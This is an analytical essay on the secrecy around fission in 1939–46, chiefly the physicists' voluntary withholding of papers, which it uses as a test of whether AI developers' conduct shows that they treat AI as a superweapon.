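# Fission secrecy and the Manhattan Project as a test of whether AI is treated as a superweapon

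## What the comparison asks, and the history behind it

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Secrecy began before the project, when a few physicists started withholding papers on nuclear fission, the process that powers the bomb, in 1939 because they feared that scientists in Nazi Germany would read them. The project's rules then kept most of its workers from knowing its purpose. In 1944, its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4% of US GDP, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 continued the secrecy in peacetime by making atomic information secret from the moment it exists.

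Some writers now compare the treatment of artificial intelligence with this record. People who build AI or advise governments about it sometimes say that it could decide the military balance between states. People who believed this about fission hid results, guarded laboratories, spent heavily and changed the law. Can an outsider tell from what companies and governments do whether they believe the same about AI?

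Whether AI is treated as a superweapon is a separate question from whether it is one, and it matters in its own right. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, warned a US Senate subcommittee that what states think about the feasibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and about the reward for getting it first, could matter as much as the technology. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. A government that expects a rival to win everything by getting AGI first may decide to attack before the rival gets it.

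### Superweapon or general-purpose technology

A superweapon is a technology that could give its first possessor decisive military power over all rivals. Mitre calls this danger the "wonder weapon" problem. His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could strike first in cyberspace and leave the enemy unable to strike back there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the word "superweapon" and distinguishes two tiers of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most contests but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly" it would not have to fear even those, perhaps because it could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher. Strictly, only a strategic monopoly meets the definition of a superweapon's advantage. The paper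 adds that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all later military invention. AI could therefore lead to superweapons even if no AI system were one itself.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, becomes powerful by spreading gradually through the whole economy. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, list three traits on which economists largely agree. The technology keeps improving, many industries use it in many ways, and its full benefit arrives only after people adapt the machines and practices around it. Factories, for example, needed better machine tools before they could get the most out of electric motors. Ding and Dafoe argue that the military effects are also broad, slow and partly indirect, since a more productive industry can arm a country better. Inventors had the dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in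 1886, but electricity took decades to spread through the armed forces. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit the wider change, and Britain led in military electrification. Mitre describes the same pattern as a problem of "systemic shifts", in which adopting a technology matters more than inventing it.

If possessing a technology first is decisive, a single stolen file could forfeit the advantage, so a government has reason to sacrifice a lot for secrecy. If the gain comes from using the technology across an economy, the government has less to keep secret and more reason to spread the technology at home. The online essay *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* applies this to AGI. If AGI is "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of production processes combine with their own tools and infrastructure,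 a government could keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry that supplies the intelligence. According to the essay, most military technology is like this, and the atomic bomb is unusual.

AI could turn out to be both, and Mitre lists the two problems side by side. It may also be hard to tell when a superweapon has arrived. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive samples from the air, but according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, there will probably be no comparable sign of superintelligence. The comparison also has to account for people who do not believe that AI is a superweapon but may still think it as important as electricity, because they too will invest in it, argue over it and guard parts of it.

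### How conduct bears on belief

One could simply ask the people concerned. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. But such words cost little, and a company that wants investors and recruits can profit from them whatever its leaders think. Costly conduct may be better evidence. How much better depends on two probabilities, which Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines as follows:

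Posterior odds of belief = prior odds of belief × P(conduct given belief) ÷ P(conduct given no belief)

The prior odds are the observer's odds that an actor believes AI to be a superweapon before looking at the actor's conduct, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(conduct given belief) is the probability that an actor with this belief would behave in this way, and P(conduct given no belief) is the probability that an actor without it would. When the first is much larger than the second, the conduct is strong evidence of belief. When they are equal, their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so conduct that would occur anyway is not evidence of belief. For example, a software firm would keep its source code private just to protect its revenue, so its secrecy doesn't show that it considers the code a weapon.

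Ord recounts that Soviet scientists made an inference of this kind during the war, realising that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from journals. Their silence was strong evidence because academic physicists' careers depend on publishing, and it was very unlikely that so many would stop at once without a military secret.

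The same rule applies when the expected conduct is missing, but with the probabilities of *not* acting in place of the probabilities of acting. An unguarded laboratory is strong evidence against belief if believers would almost certainly guard theirs, but weak evidence if believers often fail to. Believers sometimes do fail to, as the Soviet bomb programme shows. The people running it knew what they were building, yet Ord tells of a physicist who got lost on his first visit to its Moscow laboratory and learned from a gang of children that the atomic bomb was over the fence. Ord tentatively attributes the lax security to the Soviets being behind and thinking they had less to lose from spies.

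Several signs of belief can also share one cause. A company may vet its staff, restrict access to its files and publish less because it has a strict head of security. An observer who treats these as three independent signs, and multiplies their ratios, will count the same thing three times. Putting actual numbers into the formula is even harder and requires evidence from other technologies.

### The physics of the bomb

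An atom's nucleus consists of protons, which carry electric charge, and neutrons, which don't. In fission, a neutron strikes a large nucleus, such as that of uranium, and splits it into smaller ones, releasing energy and more neutrons. If on average more than one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of splits grows exponentially in a chain reaction. Because one nucleus yields very little energy, the number has to grow enormously, by more than 20 orders of magnitude (a one followed by more than 20 zeros) according to Ord. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits more readily. Slow neutrons are more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so a nuclear reactor sets its uranium within a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them.

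A reactor releases its energy steadily, whereas a bomb has to complete its reaction before the heat drives the material apart. That takes fast neutrons and concentrated fuel, and there were two ways to get the fuel. One was to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which required vast industrial plants because the two are chemically identical. The other was to make plutonium. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which also sustains a chain reaction and is far easier to separate from the uranium because chemists can do it. A plutonium bomb was harder to design, however, because it required implosion, in which explosives crush the plutonium inwards very fast. The plutonium route gave military value to routine measurements, such as how many neutrons graphite absorbs. A country that overestimated this number would reject graphite as a moderator and have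 to rely on heavy water, which was scarce.

### From the discovery of fission to the Atomic Energy Act

Less than eight years separate the discovery from the law, and Ord's history supplies most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovers fission in uranium and publishes almost at once. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out the basic theory within weeks. |
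| January 1939 | The news becomes public, and several physicists independently see that a chain reaction may be possible. |
| March and April 1939 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris publishes two papers in *Nature*. The April paper shows that fission frees enough neutrons for a chain reaction. |
| 29 April 1939 | The *New York Times* discusses the possibility of large fission explosions. On the same day Germany holds a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in its war office follows. |
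| October 1939 | President Roosevelt receives the letter of warning that Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard prepared in August. The government sets up a Uranium Committee. |
| May 1940 | American physicists work out that plutonium should serve for a bomb, and keep the idea secret. |
| Early 1941 | Glenn Seaborg's team isolates plutonium. |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the American project, which receives high priority for supplies. |
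| June 1944 | The project's workforce peaks at a little over 125,000. |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Three days after Nagasaki it releases the Smyth Report, a public account of the project that leaves out implosion and other key details. |
| August 1946 | The Atomic Energy Act becomes law. |

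Four kinds of conduct in this history have counterparts in AI: publication, internal secrecy, law and spending. At first, individual scientists decided what to publish. Szilard's campaign to keep fission results out of the journals is the best-known case of protective secrecy, which means withholding knowledge because others could do harm with it. Competitive secrecy means withholding knowledge to keep priority, profit or a lead, and the two can look the same from outside. In AI, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide whether to publish their methods for training a model and whether to release the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

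The Manhattan Project's main secrecy rule was compartmentalization, which gave each worker only the information their task required. An AI company can apply the same rule to its weights and methods. The 1946 Act went further by creating a category of atomic information, Restricted Data, which US law keeps secret unless the government releases it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without any official decision.

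The useful measure of spending is the peak-year share, which is a programme's spending in its costliest year divided by that year's GDP or federal outlays. The nearest figure for AI is technology companies' capital expenditure, or capex, which is their spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. But the US government paid for the bomb and did not plan to sell it, whereas AI, as Mitre said in a video accompanying his testimony, is "not being developed by government". A company may build data centres simply because it expects to sell what they produce.

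### How the comparison entered the AI debate

Writers on AI were drawing lessons from the bomb before the subject became political. Ord wrote his history in 2022 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and cautioned that the new technologies are not weapons and that the world is not on the brink of total war. A 2023 blog post, *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, used the historian Richard Rhodes's account to look for similarities and differences between AI and the bomb. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI reached a wide public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*. Among its early critics, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that its forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions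 that needed much more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner's chapter on securing the labs makes the comparison most sharply. The leading labs, he writes, believe they are building the most powerful weapon America has ever had, "but they do not treat it as such". By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and the labs judged their security by the standard of technology startups. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months they would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party. To prevent this, he wanted isolated and guarded data centres, security clearances and rigid separation of information, many of them similar to measures Groves used in the Manhattan Project. Most of the evidence is insider testimony and rumour, though he also cites the indictment of a Google employee who copied confidential files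 into a notes application and took them out as PDFs.

Aschenbrenner takes the labs' belief as given and condemns their conduct, whereas the test of belief uses their conduct to judge whether they hold that belief. Lax security is consistent with both readings. Which is better depends partly on how often sincere believers would be lax. Aschenbrenner suggests why they might be: a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security falls behind competitors that do not.

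In *The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He did not insist on literal nationalisation, and thought the arrangement might resemble the defence department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also expected the government to be late, as it had been with the bomb. The Uranium Committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting, and for months it ignored a British report that a bomb could be built. Aschenbrenner dates the full-scale American effort to December 1941, while Ord counts major commitment only from September 1942. An observer in 1940 would have correctly concluded from the government's conduct that it did not believe in the bomb, but could not have learned from that conduct whether a bomb was possible.

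Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed, but no government takeover has followed. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) describes the accord that President Trump reached with the developers in 2026 as putting outside evaluators in their labs. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) was still calling for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The analogy has spread, and *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". It has also met resistance, most recently from Gibbons (2026), who blames nuclear analogies for misdirecting AI policy in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

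Aschenbrenner's historical case depends on secrecy about graphite. In 1940 Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, and after appeals from Szilard he reluctantly kept the result secret. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement of graphite and judged it useless. Aschenbrenner argues that the German project turned to heavy water because it had no published figure from Fermi to correct Bothe's, and that this "decisive wrong path" doomed it.

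Ord confirms the German error and Szilard's success with Fermi, but he also reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that needed it appear not to have noticed. So the Germans might have overlooked Fermi's paper too, although his name would have drawn more readers. Graphite was not their only difficulty, because they also did most of their reactor experiments with uranium in layers and tried the more efficient lattice only in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Fermi's silence may well have delayed Germany, but the evidence is too weak to show that it decided the race.

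## The physicists who held back fission papers, 1939–40

For more than a year before Fermi kept quiet about graphite, American physicists published nearly everything they learned about fission, and Szilard's first attempt to stop them failed. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced the episode together from letters, telegrams and interviews. Szilard's *America 1938 through November 1940*, a transcript of memories he recorded long afterwards, adds several conversations.

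Szilard began worrying about nuclear secrets before anyone knew of fission. As a refugee in England in the 1930s, he thought that some element might sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret because it might lead to explosives. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. His colleagues thought that his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. According to Weart, they also suspected that he wanted money from the patent, though he had sought secrecy because of the danger.

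### A ten per cent chance

When Szilard heard of fission in January 1939, he saw that a splitting uranium nucleus should give off neutrons, and he wanted to keep this from the Germans if it proved true. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to speak to Fermi, who had just arrived there. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at ten per cent. Szilard remembered Rabi replying that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

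One can write Rabi's point as an inequality. Keeping a result secret is worthwhile if

p × s × H > C

where p is the probability that the result leads to a usable weapon, s is the probability that silence would keep the weapon from the enemy, H is the harm if the enemy gets it, and C is the cost of keeping quiet. A large H can make up for a small p. Szilard said later that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the ten per cent and still disagreed about what to do.

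The inequality also shows why it is hard to tell what a physicist believes from his decision to publish. He might publish because he thinks the bomb is unlikely, because he thinks the secret will get out anyway, or because silence would ruin his career. All three motives appear in the events of the next few weeks.

### The letter of 2 February and the vote in March

Late in January Szilard learned that Hans Halban, a physicist in Paris, had sent a telegram reading "Joliot's experiments secret" to a colleague who was visiting Columbia. Halban worked with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who then published under the name Joliot. Szilard assumed that Joliot was already looking for neutrons from fission and was keeping quiet, as scientists traditionally did, so that no rival could profit from a hint. He recognised that this was different from the secrecy he wanted. But he was wrong about the experiment.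 Weart found that Joliot began work on fission only after Halban's colleague had left Paris, and that it is unclear what the telegram was about.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that fission might free neutrons, that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists in New York were considering whether to stop publication. He did not yet ask Joliot to do anything. He said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps, and was writing only so that Joliot would understand it. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot to ask for help for another Italian refugee. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. So the French learned that they had competition, and had no reason to think that Fermi supported Szilard. When no cable had come after some weeks, they assumed that Szilard had given up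 the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does free neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group saw them in a separate experiment. The physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and the next day the physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal.

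A few days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington to decide whether to let the journal print the papers. Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi regarded it as part of scientific morality, but said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

Then they heard about the French report. Fermi said there was now no secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He added that if the Americans stayed silent, competition would force Joliot to do the same, because they would know his results and he would not know theirs. Fermi was unconvinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department.

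### The proposal to Paris

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, knew Halban well. On 31 March, without waiting for Pegram, he sent Halban a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. Weisskopf and Szilard proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals as usual, but that the journals delay printing them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, the physicists would send their manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

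The date a journal received a paper would later show who had made the discovery first, so an author could delay publication without losing credit. Physicists could continue the work by sharing manuscripts. The scheme thus reduced C, the loss from staying silent, for everyone who joined. It also made silence weaker evidence of belief in the bomb, since a physicist who thought the bomb unlikely would lose little by taking part.

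Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, to ask whether *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* would help. Eugene Wigner, a third Hungarian refugee, wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge for support and warned that the Americans could not hold back their papers for long if others published. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft promptly promised support and expected the British journals to cooperate. In the United States, the group won over Merle Tuve's laboratory at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had done its own neutron experiments, and told John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, about the plan.

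Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose theory of the atom had made him an authority among the other physicists, was visiting America. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought it nearly impossible to hide important results from military experts, but he agreed to the plan. He drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing, though Weart notes that he apparently did not post it at once. NIST's history of its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, portrays Bohr as the spokesman of the foreign-born scientists, urging restriction from the start, but the letters Weart used suggest that he was more reluctant.

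### Why Joliot published

Joliot's team discussed the telegram at length. Hitler's advance alarmed them too, but they expected industrial reactors long before any bomb. They pictured a bomb as several tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team also doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the margins of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them more easily. If somebody else published first, the French could lose the credit and, with it, the money they needed to develop reactors. They also thought copies of the manuscripts were likely to reach Germany or the Soviet Union, in which case even a perfect pact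 would not help much. In terms of the inequality, they thought p and s were small and C was large. Weart's evidence for these reasons includes testimony that Lew Kowarski, the third member of the team, gave to an American patent compensation board in 1967. The occasion may have led him to stress the industrial side.

The French gave only one reason at the time. Around 5 April they cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about neutrons that Richard Roberts had observed in Tuve's laboratory. Szilard replied that these were harmless. Roberts had seen delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments emit in the seconds after fission and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard added that the laboratory had promised to withhold its later papers. Joliot cabled back that he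 had studied the question and his opinion was "to publish now".

Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account known as the Smyth Report, that Joliot refused "apparently" because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Smyth was probably thinking of the letter in which Roberts reported the same delayed neutrons. Weart's version is better founded because he quotes the cables, in which the French complained about the news agency. But neither the news item nor the letter looks like the real reason, because Szilard answered the objection and, unless the last two cables crossed, Joliot published anyway.

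Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless. He later told Szilard that he had been influenced by what Rabi found on a visit to the University of Illinois. The physicist Maurice Goldhaber there knew the Columbia results, so Rabi concluded that they had leaked. In fact Szilard had sent them to Goldhaber, who had promised to keep them secret, as part of the scheme's sharing of results with trusted laboratories. The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers in April, including the one by Szilard and Zinn.

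On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Weart traces official research programmes to this paper. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists, but he is less sure of this.

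Weart writes that Szilard's group came "within an inch of success". The group did come close to an agreement, lacking mainly the French, but even a complete agreement might not have kept Germany from a uranium programme. German chemists had discovered fission, and anyone could already read in the March *Nature* paper that it frees neutrons. The pact could still have kept the number of neutrons secret, since it was hard to measure and few laboratories had the equipment, and this might have delayed a German programme by some months.

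### Self-censorship before Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and anything else of remotely military interest. Because they withheld so much else, their silence on fission is little evidence of how they viewed it in particular. Physicists in the neutral United States and Soviet Union kept publishing almost as before. By October, nearly a hundred articles on fission had appeared worldwide, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*.

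A later paper from Joliot's team, on uranium in water, helped Szilard himself. He received it early in 1940 and calculated from it that such a system came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. He thought it would succeed with graphite in place of the water. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper with calculations for a uranium-graphite reactor and asked Tate not to print it until further notice. Tate otherwise handled the paper normally, accepting it in April and asking Szilard to shorten it.

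Szilard withheld this paper because he considered it dangerous, but he also used it to press the government to act. The government's Uranium Committee had done almost nothing since the autumn, and he told Einstein that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Einstein passed this on, and the committee met again at the end of April. Szilard's belief that a bomb was possible explains both his silence and his threat to publish, but someone who knew only of the threat might have concluded that he didn't think the paper was dangerous.

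He had also been pressing Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, for a general policy on secrecy. He wrote that young physicists who had not yet made a name should be compensated if they gave up publishing, and suggested an addition to their salaries. According to Weart, the only response he got at the April meeting came from Admiral Harold Bowen, who was observing and suggested that the scientists get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves.

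Szilard remembered the meeting a little differently, with the committee asking him to defer his paper. On 23 May, less than a month after the meeting, he told Tate that Briggs had made the request. Weart's statement that the government would do nothing therefore goes too far, though he is right that it set up no system of censorship.

In late April Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who had worked with Fermi on fission from the start, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof. At the end of May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, and that this element should undergo fission. Turner thought his idea too speculative to do any harm but wanted someone else to judge. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, and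 Turner asked the *Physical Review* to wait.

On 15 June the journal printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and obtained neptunium. This was the first step in the process Turner had predicted. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson, who were studying elements heavier than uranium, had not seen the connection with bombs and so had not defied anyone. Turner's paper might have shown them the connection, but he had withheld it. An author who did not know the existing secrets might not recognise a new one, so voluntary silence required somebody who knew the secrets to read papers before publication.

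### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed such a system. He had learned of the problem in conversations with Szilard and Wigner, and he raised it at a meeting of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council put the mathematician Luther Eisenhart in charge of a new committee on publications in all fields of military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

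When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it by post to the subcommittee members for advice on whether to publish, then told the editor the result. They let harmless papers through but restricted sensitive ones to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit said he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Like Weisskopf's telegram, this protected the authors' priority. According to the National Academy of Sciences, 237 journals were cooperating within a year, across every field with a bearing on defence.

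Smyth dates Breit's proposal to the April 1940 meeting of the council's Division of Physical Sciences, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The Academy's history suggests a way to reconcile the two dates, with a proposal in the spring and a formal committee in June, but its author had read both Smyth and Weart and so is not an independent source on every point. Szilard's actions fit this sequence. In late May he was still telling Tate that he would have to consult colleagues about withholding papers in general, and he was asking the chemist Harold Urey to set up a committee. He is unlikely to have done so if Breit's committee had been at work since April. Most likely, Breit made his proposal in April and his committee began work in June.

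Breit described the committee's early days in the interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975). He named his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He sent papers to Fermi, Wigner, Urey and others without official clearance, and had great trouble over the physicist Hans Bethe, whom somebody in a high position considered unreliable. Szilard had campaigned longest for secrecy, but Breit left him off the body that enforced it. There was some prejudice against Szilard. Breit's memory was not perfect after 35 years. He recalled Frank Jewett, the Academy's president, as chairman of the main committee, but Smyth and the Academy both name Eisenhart.

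Physicists ran all this almost without the government. Weart says there was "no government participation", but Smyth's list of members includes Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's Uranium Committee. The arrangement was still voluntary, and Smyth congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. It was nominally in force as late as June 1945, but by then the reviewing committee had almost nothing to read because most physicists had gone into war work, and those building the bomb were under the Army's secrecy rules.

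### How many papers, and when they appeared

The closest thing to a count of the withheld papers is a list that Tate sent to the president of the American Physical Society on 5 March 1946. It contained 18 articles and letters to the editor that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Many of them appeared in the *Physical Review* that April. The list covers only papers that Tate was ready to print in one journal, so the committee may well have stopped more. Szilard's reactor paper, for instance, was still unpublished in August 1946, when he told Tate that the Army had asked him to hold it back. A full count would probably have to start from Breit's correspondence with Tate in the American Institute of Physics' *Physical Review records, 1940-1947*.

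There were only eighteen papers, but they included the discovery of plutonium. McMillan had published the first step towards plutonium in June 1940, but he withheld the next one seven months later. He, Glenn Seaborg and their colleagues had submitted their reports early in 1941. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) cites a footnote that the journal added five years later, which confirms the date of receipt and states that the authors had "voluntarily withheld" the work. Seaborg and McMillan still received credit for the discovery, and shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

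The number of papers also understates the effect, because physicists who expect a committee to stop their work may not write it up. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had begun to appear once a month instead of twice because so little new research was free of secrecy.

The physicists released the papers almost as informally as they had withheld them. Tate judged that the Smyth Report had already indicated everything in them. Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification, told him in April 1946 that such an article belonged to its author. Tolman said that neither author nor editor was legally required to consult anyone, though the Espionage Act made it prudent to do so. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act four months later.

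### The carbon measurement

In 1940, Fermi and Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, using graphite that the government had finally paid for. Carbon absorbs almost none, so graphite would work as a moderator. This may have been the most important result of the year. When Szilard suggested keeping it secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. He gave way only when Pegram, who had decided in favor of publication a year earlier, asked him to withhold it.

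Like Aschenbrenner, Weart links this silence to Bothe's error and the German choice of heavy water, though he says only that it might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The dates are consistent with that link, since Fermi had his value in the spring of 1940 and Bothe and his co-author dated their report 20 January 1941. If Fermi had published, Bothe could have seen a conflicting number before he finished, and would have had a reason to check his graphite.

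Other evidence in Weart's article makes the claim less certain. The French had also committed to heavy water, and when they escaped to England in 1940, the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart does not attribute either decision to a faulty measurement, so the Germans might have preferred heavy water even without Bothe's error. Weart instead concludes that Fermi's number could have redirected all three groups. This is possible, but it assumes that they would have read the paper and acted on it.

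The neglected Soviet paper on graphite that Ord describes counts against that assumption. Weart says that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. If so, publishing a correct number was not enough to get carbon taken seriously, even in the Soviet Union.

The uncertainty about the result does not make the decision a bad one. In the spring of 1940, Pegram knew that the number mattered to anyone building a reactor and that withholding it for a while would do Fermi little harm. Bothe had not yet made his error, so Pegram could not have known that withholding the number would leave that error uncorrected.

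### What each physicist believed and did

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, finds that most nuclear physicists in 1939 knew fission might lead to a bomb, but that few thought hard about it because they expected any weapon to be the work of the next generation. The letters and memories of those involved in the secrecy campaign let us compare what each person believed with what they did.

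| Physicist | Belief | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Assumed that a chain reaction would work and could lead to bombs | Campaigned for silence, published in April 1939 when the pact failed, withheld his reactor paper in 1940 |
| Weisskopf | Feared a Nazi bomb but thought the attempt at secrecy hopeless | Sent the telegram to Paris |
| Fermi | Put a chain reaction at ten per cent in early 1939 | Argued for publication each time, but accepted a delay in March 1939 and withheld the carbon value in 1940 |
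| Bohr | Doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and that secrecy could work | Agreed to the pact |
| Joliot | Expected reactors soon and a bomb only after many years, if ever | Published |
| Turner | Thought his idea about uranium-238 too speculative to do harm | Asked Szilard first, then withheld it |
| McMillan and Abelson | Saw no connection between neptunium and bombs | Published in June 1940 |
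| Breit | Thought that the bomb would come too late for the war in Europe | Ran the censorship of uranium papers |

Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted in 1939 that a bomb was near, yet two of the three agreed to keep quiet. If doubters complied two times in three and believers always did, silence would be 1.5 times as likely from a believer as from a doubter. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a silent physicist believed in the bomb would raise it only to 60%. Three people are far too few for a real estimate, and the figure for believers is generous, since the best-known believers are the ones who campaigned for secrecy. But the example shows how little an observer could learn about a physicist's beliefs from his silence once his colleagues had asked for it.

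Publishing was not reliable evidence that a physicist doubted the danger either. Szilard believed in the danger more firmly than anyone, yet he let his paper with Zinn go to print in April 1939 because Joliot had published and Pegram had decided against secrecy. A reader of the *Physical Review* that month would have seen no difference between Szilard's behavior and Fermi's. Their private arguments reflected their beliefs much more closely than their publications did, but only their friends heard them. The silence of the whole profession was more informative, and Soviet scientists later drew the right conclusion from it.

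A pact that failed in April 1939 succeeded in June 1940 partly because of new physics. By then Fermi had measured carbon's neutron absorption and Turner had predicted plutonium. But few people knew of these results, and the editors and senior scientists whose consent Breit needed had a more obvious reason to agree, because the German army was pursuing what was left of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Breit sat on the Uranium Committee in 1940 and 1941, but he also worked on fuses during the war, and he recalled thinking that the bomb would not be finished in time to help in Europe.

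## What AI developers publish and what they hold back

Breit's committee gives a fairly precise idea of what to look for in AI. If AI companies treated their research as physicists treated fission in the summer of 1940, rivals would agree to withhold their training methods because of the danger. A reviewer they all trusted would read papers before publication and record each paper's date so that its authors kept the credit. Outsiders would probably notice, because papers would stop appearing at conferences and somebody would have to run the review.

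As far as outsiders know, AI companies have no joint arrangement for withholding information. Each company decides for itself what to withhold, and they withhold a great deal, citing both danger and competition.

### Methods, weights and access

A frontier developer can withhold its training methods, a model's weights, or access to the finished model. Someone who learns the methods can build a similar model, given enough chips and data, and then improve on it. Someone who copies the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Access gives away the least, because customers send their requests to the company's computers, where the company can monitor them, refuse some and close accounts. The company can also withdraw access later, but it can't take back methods or weights once they are public.

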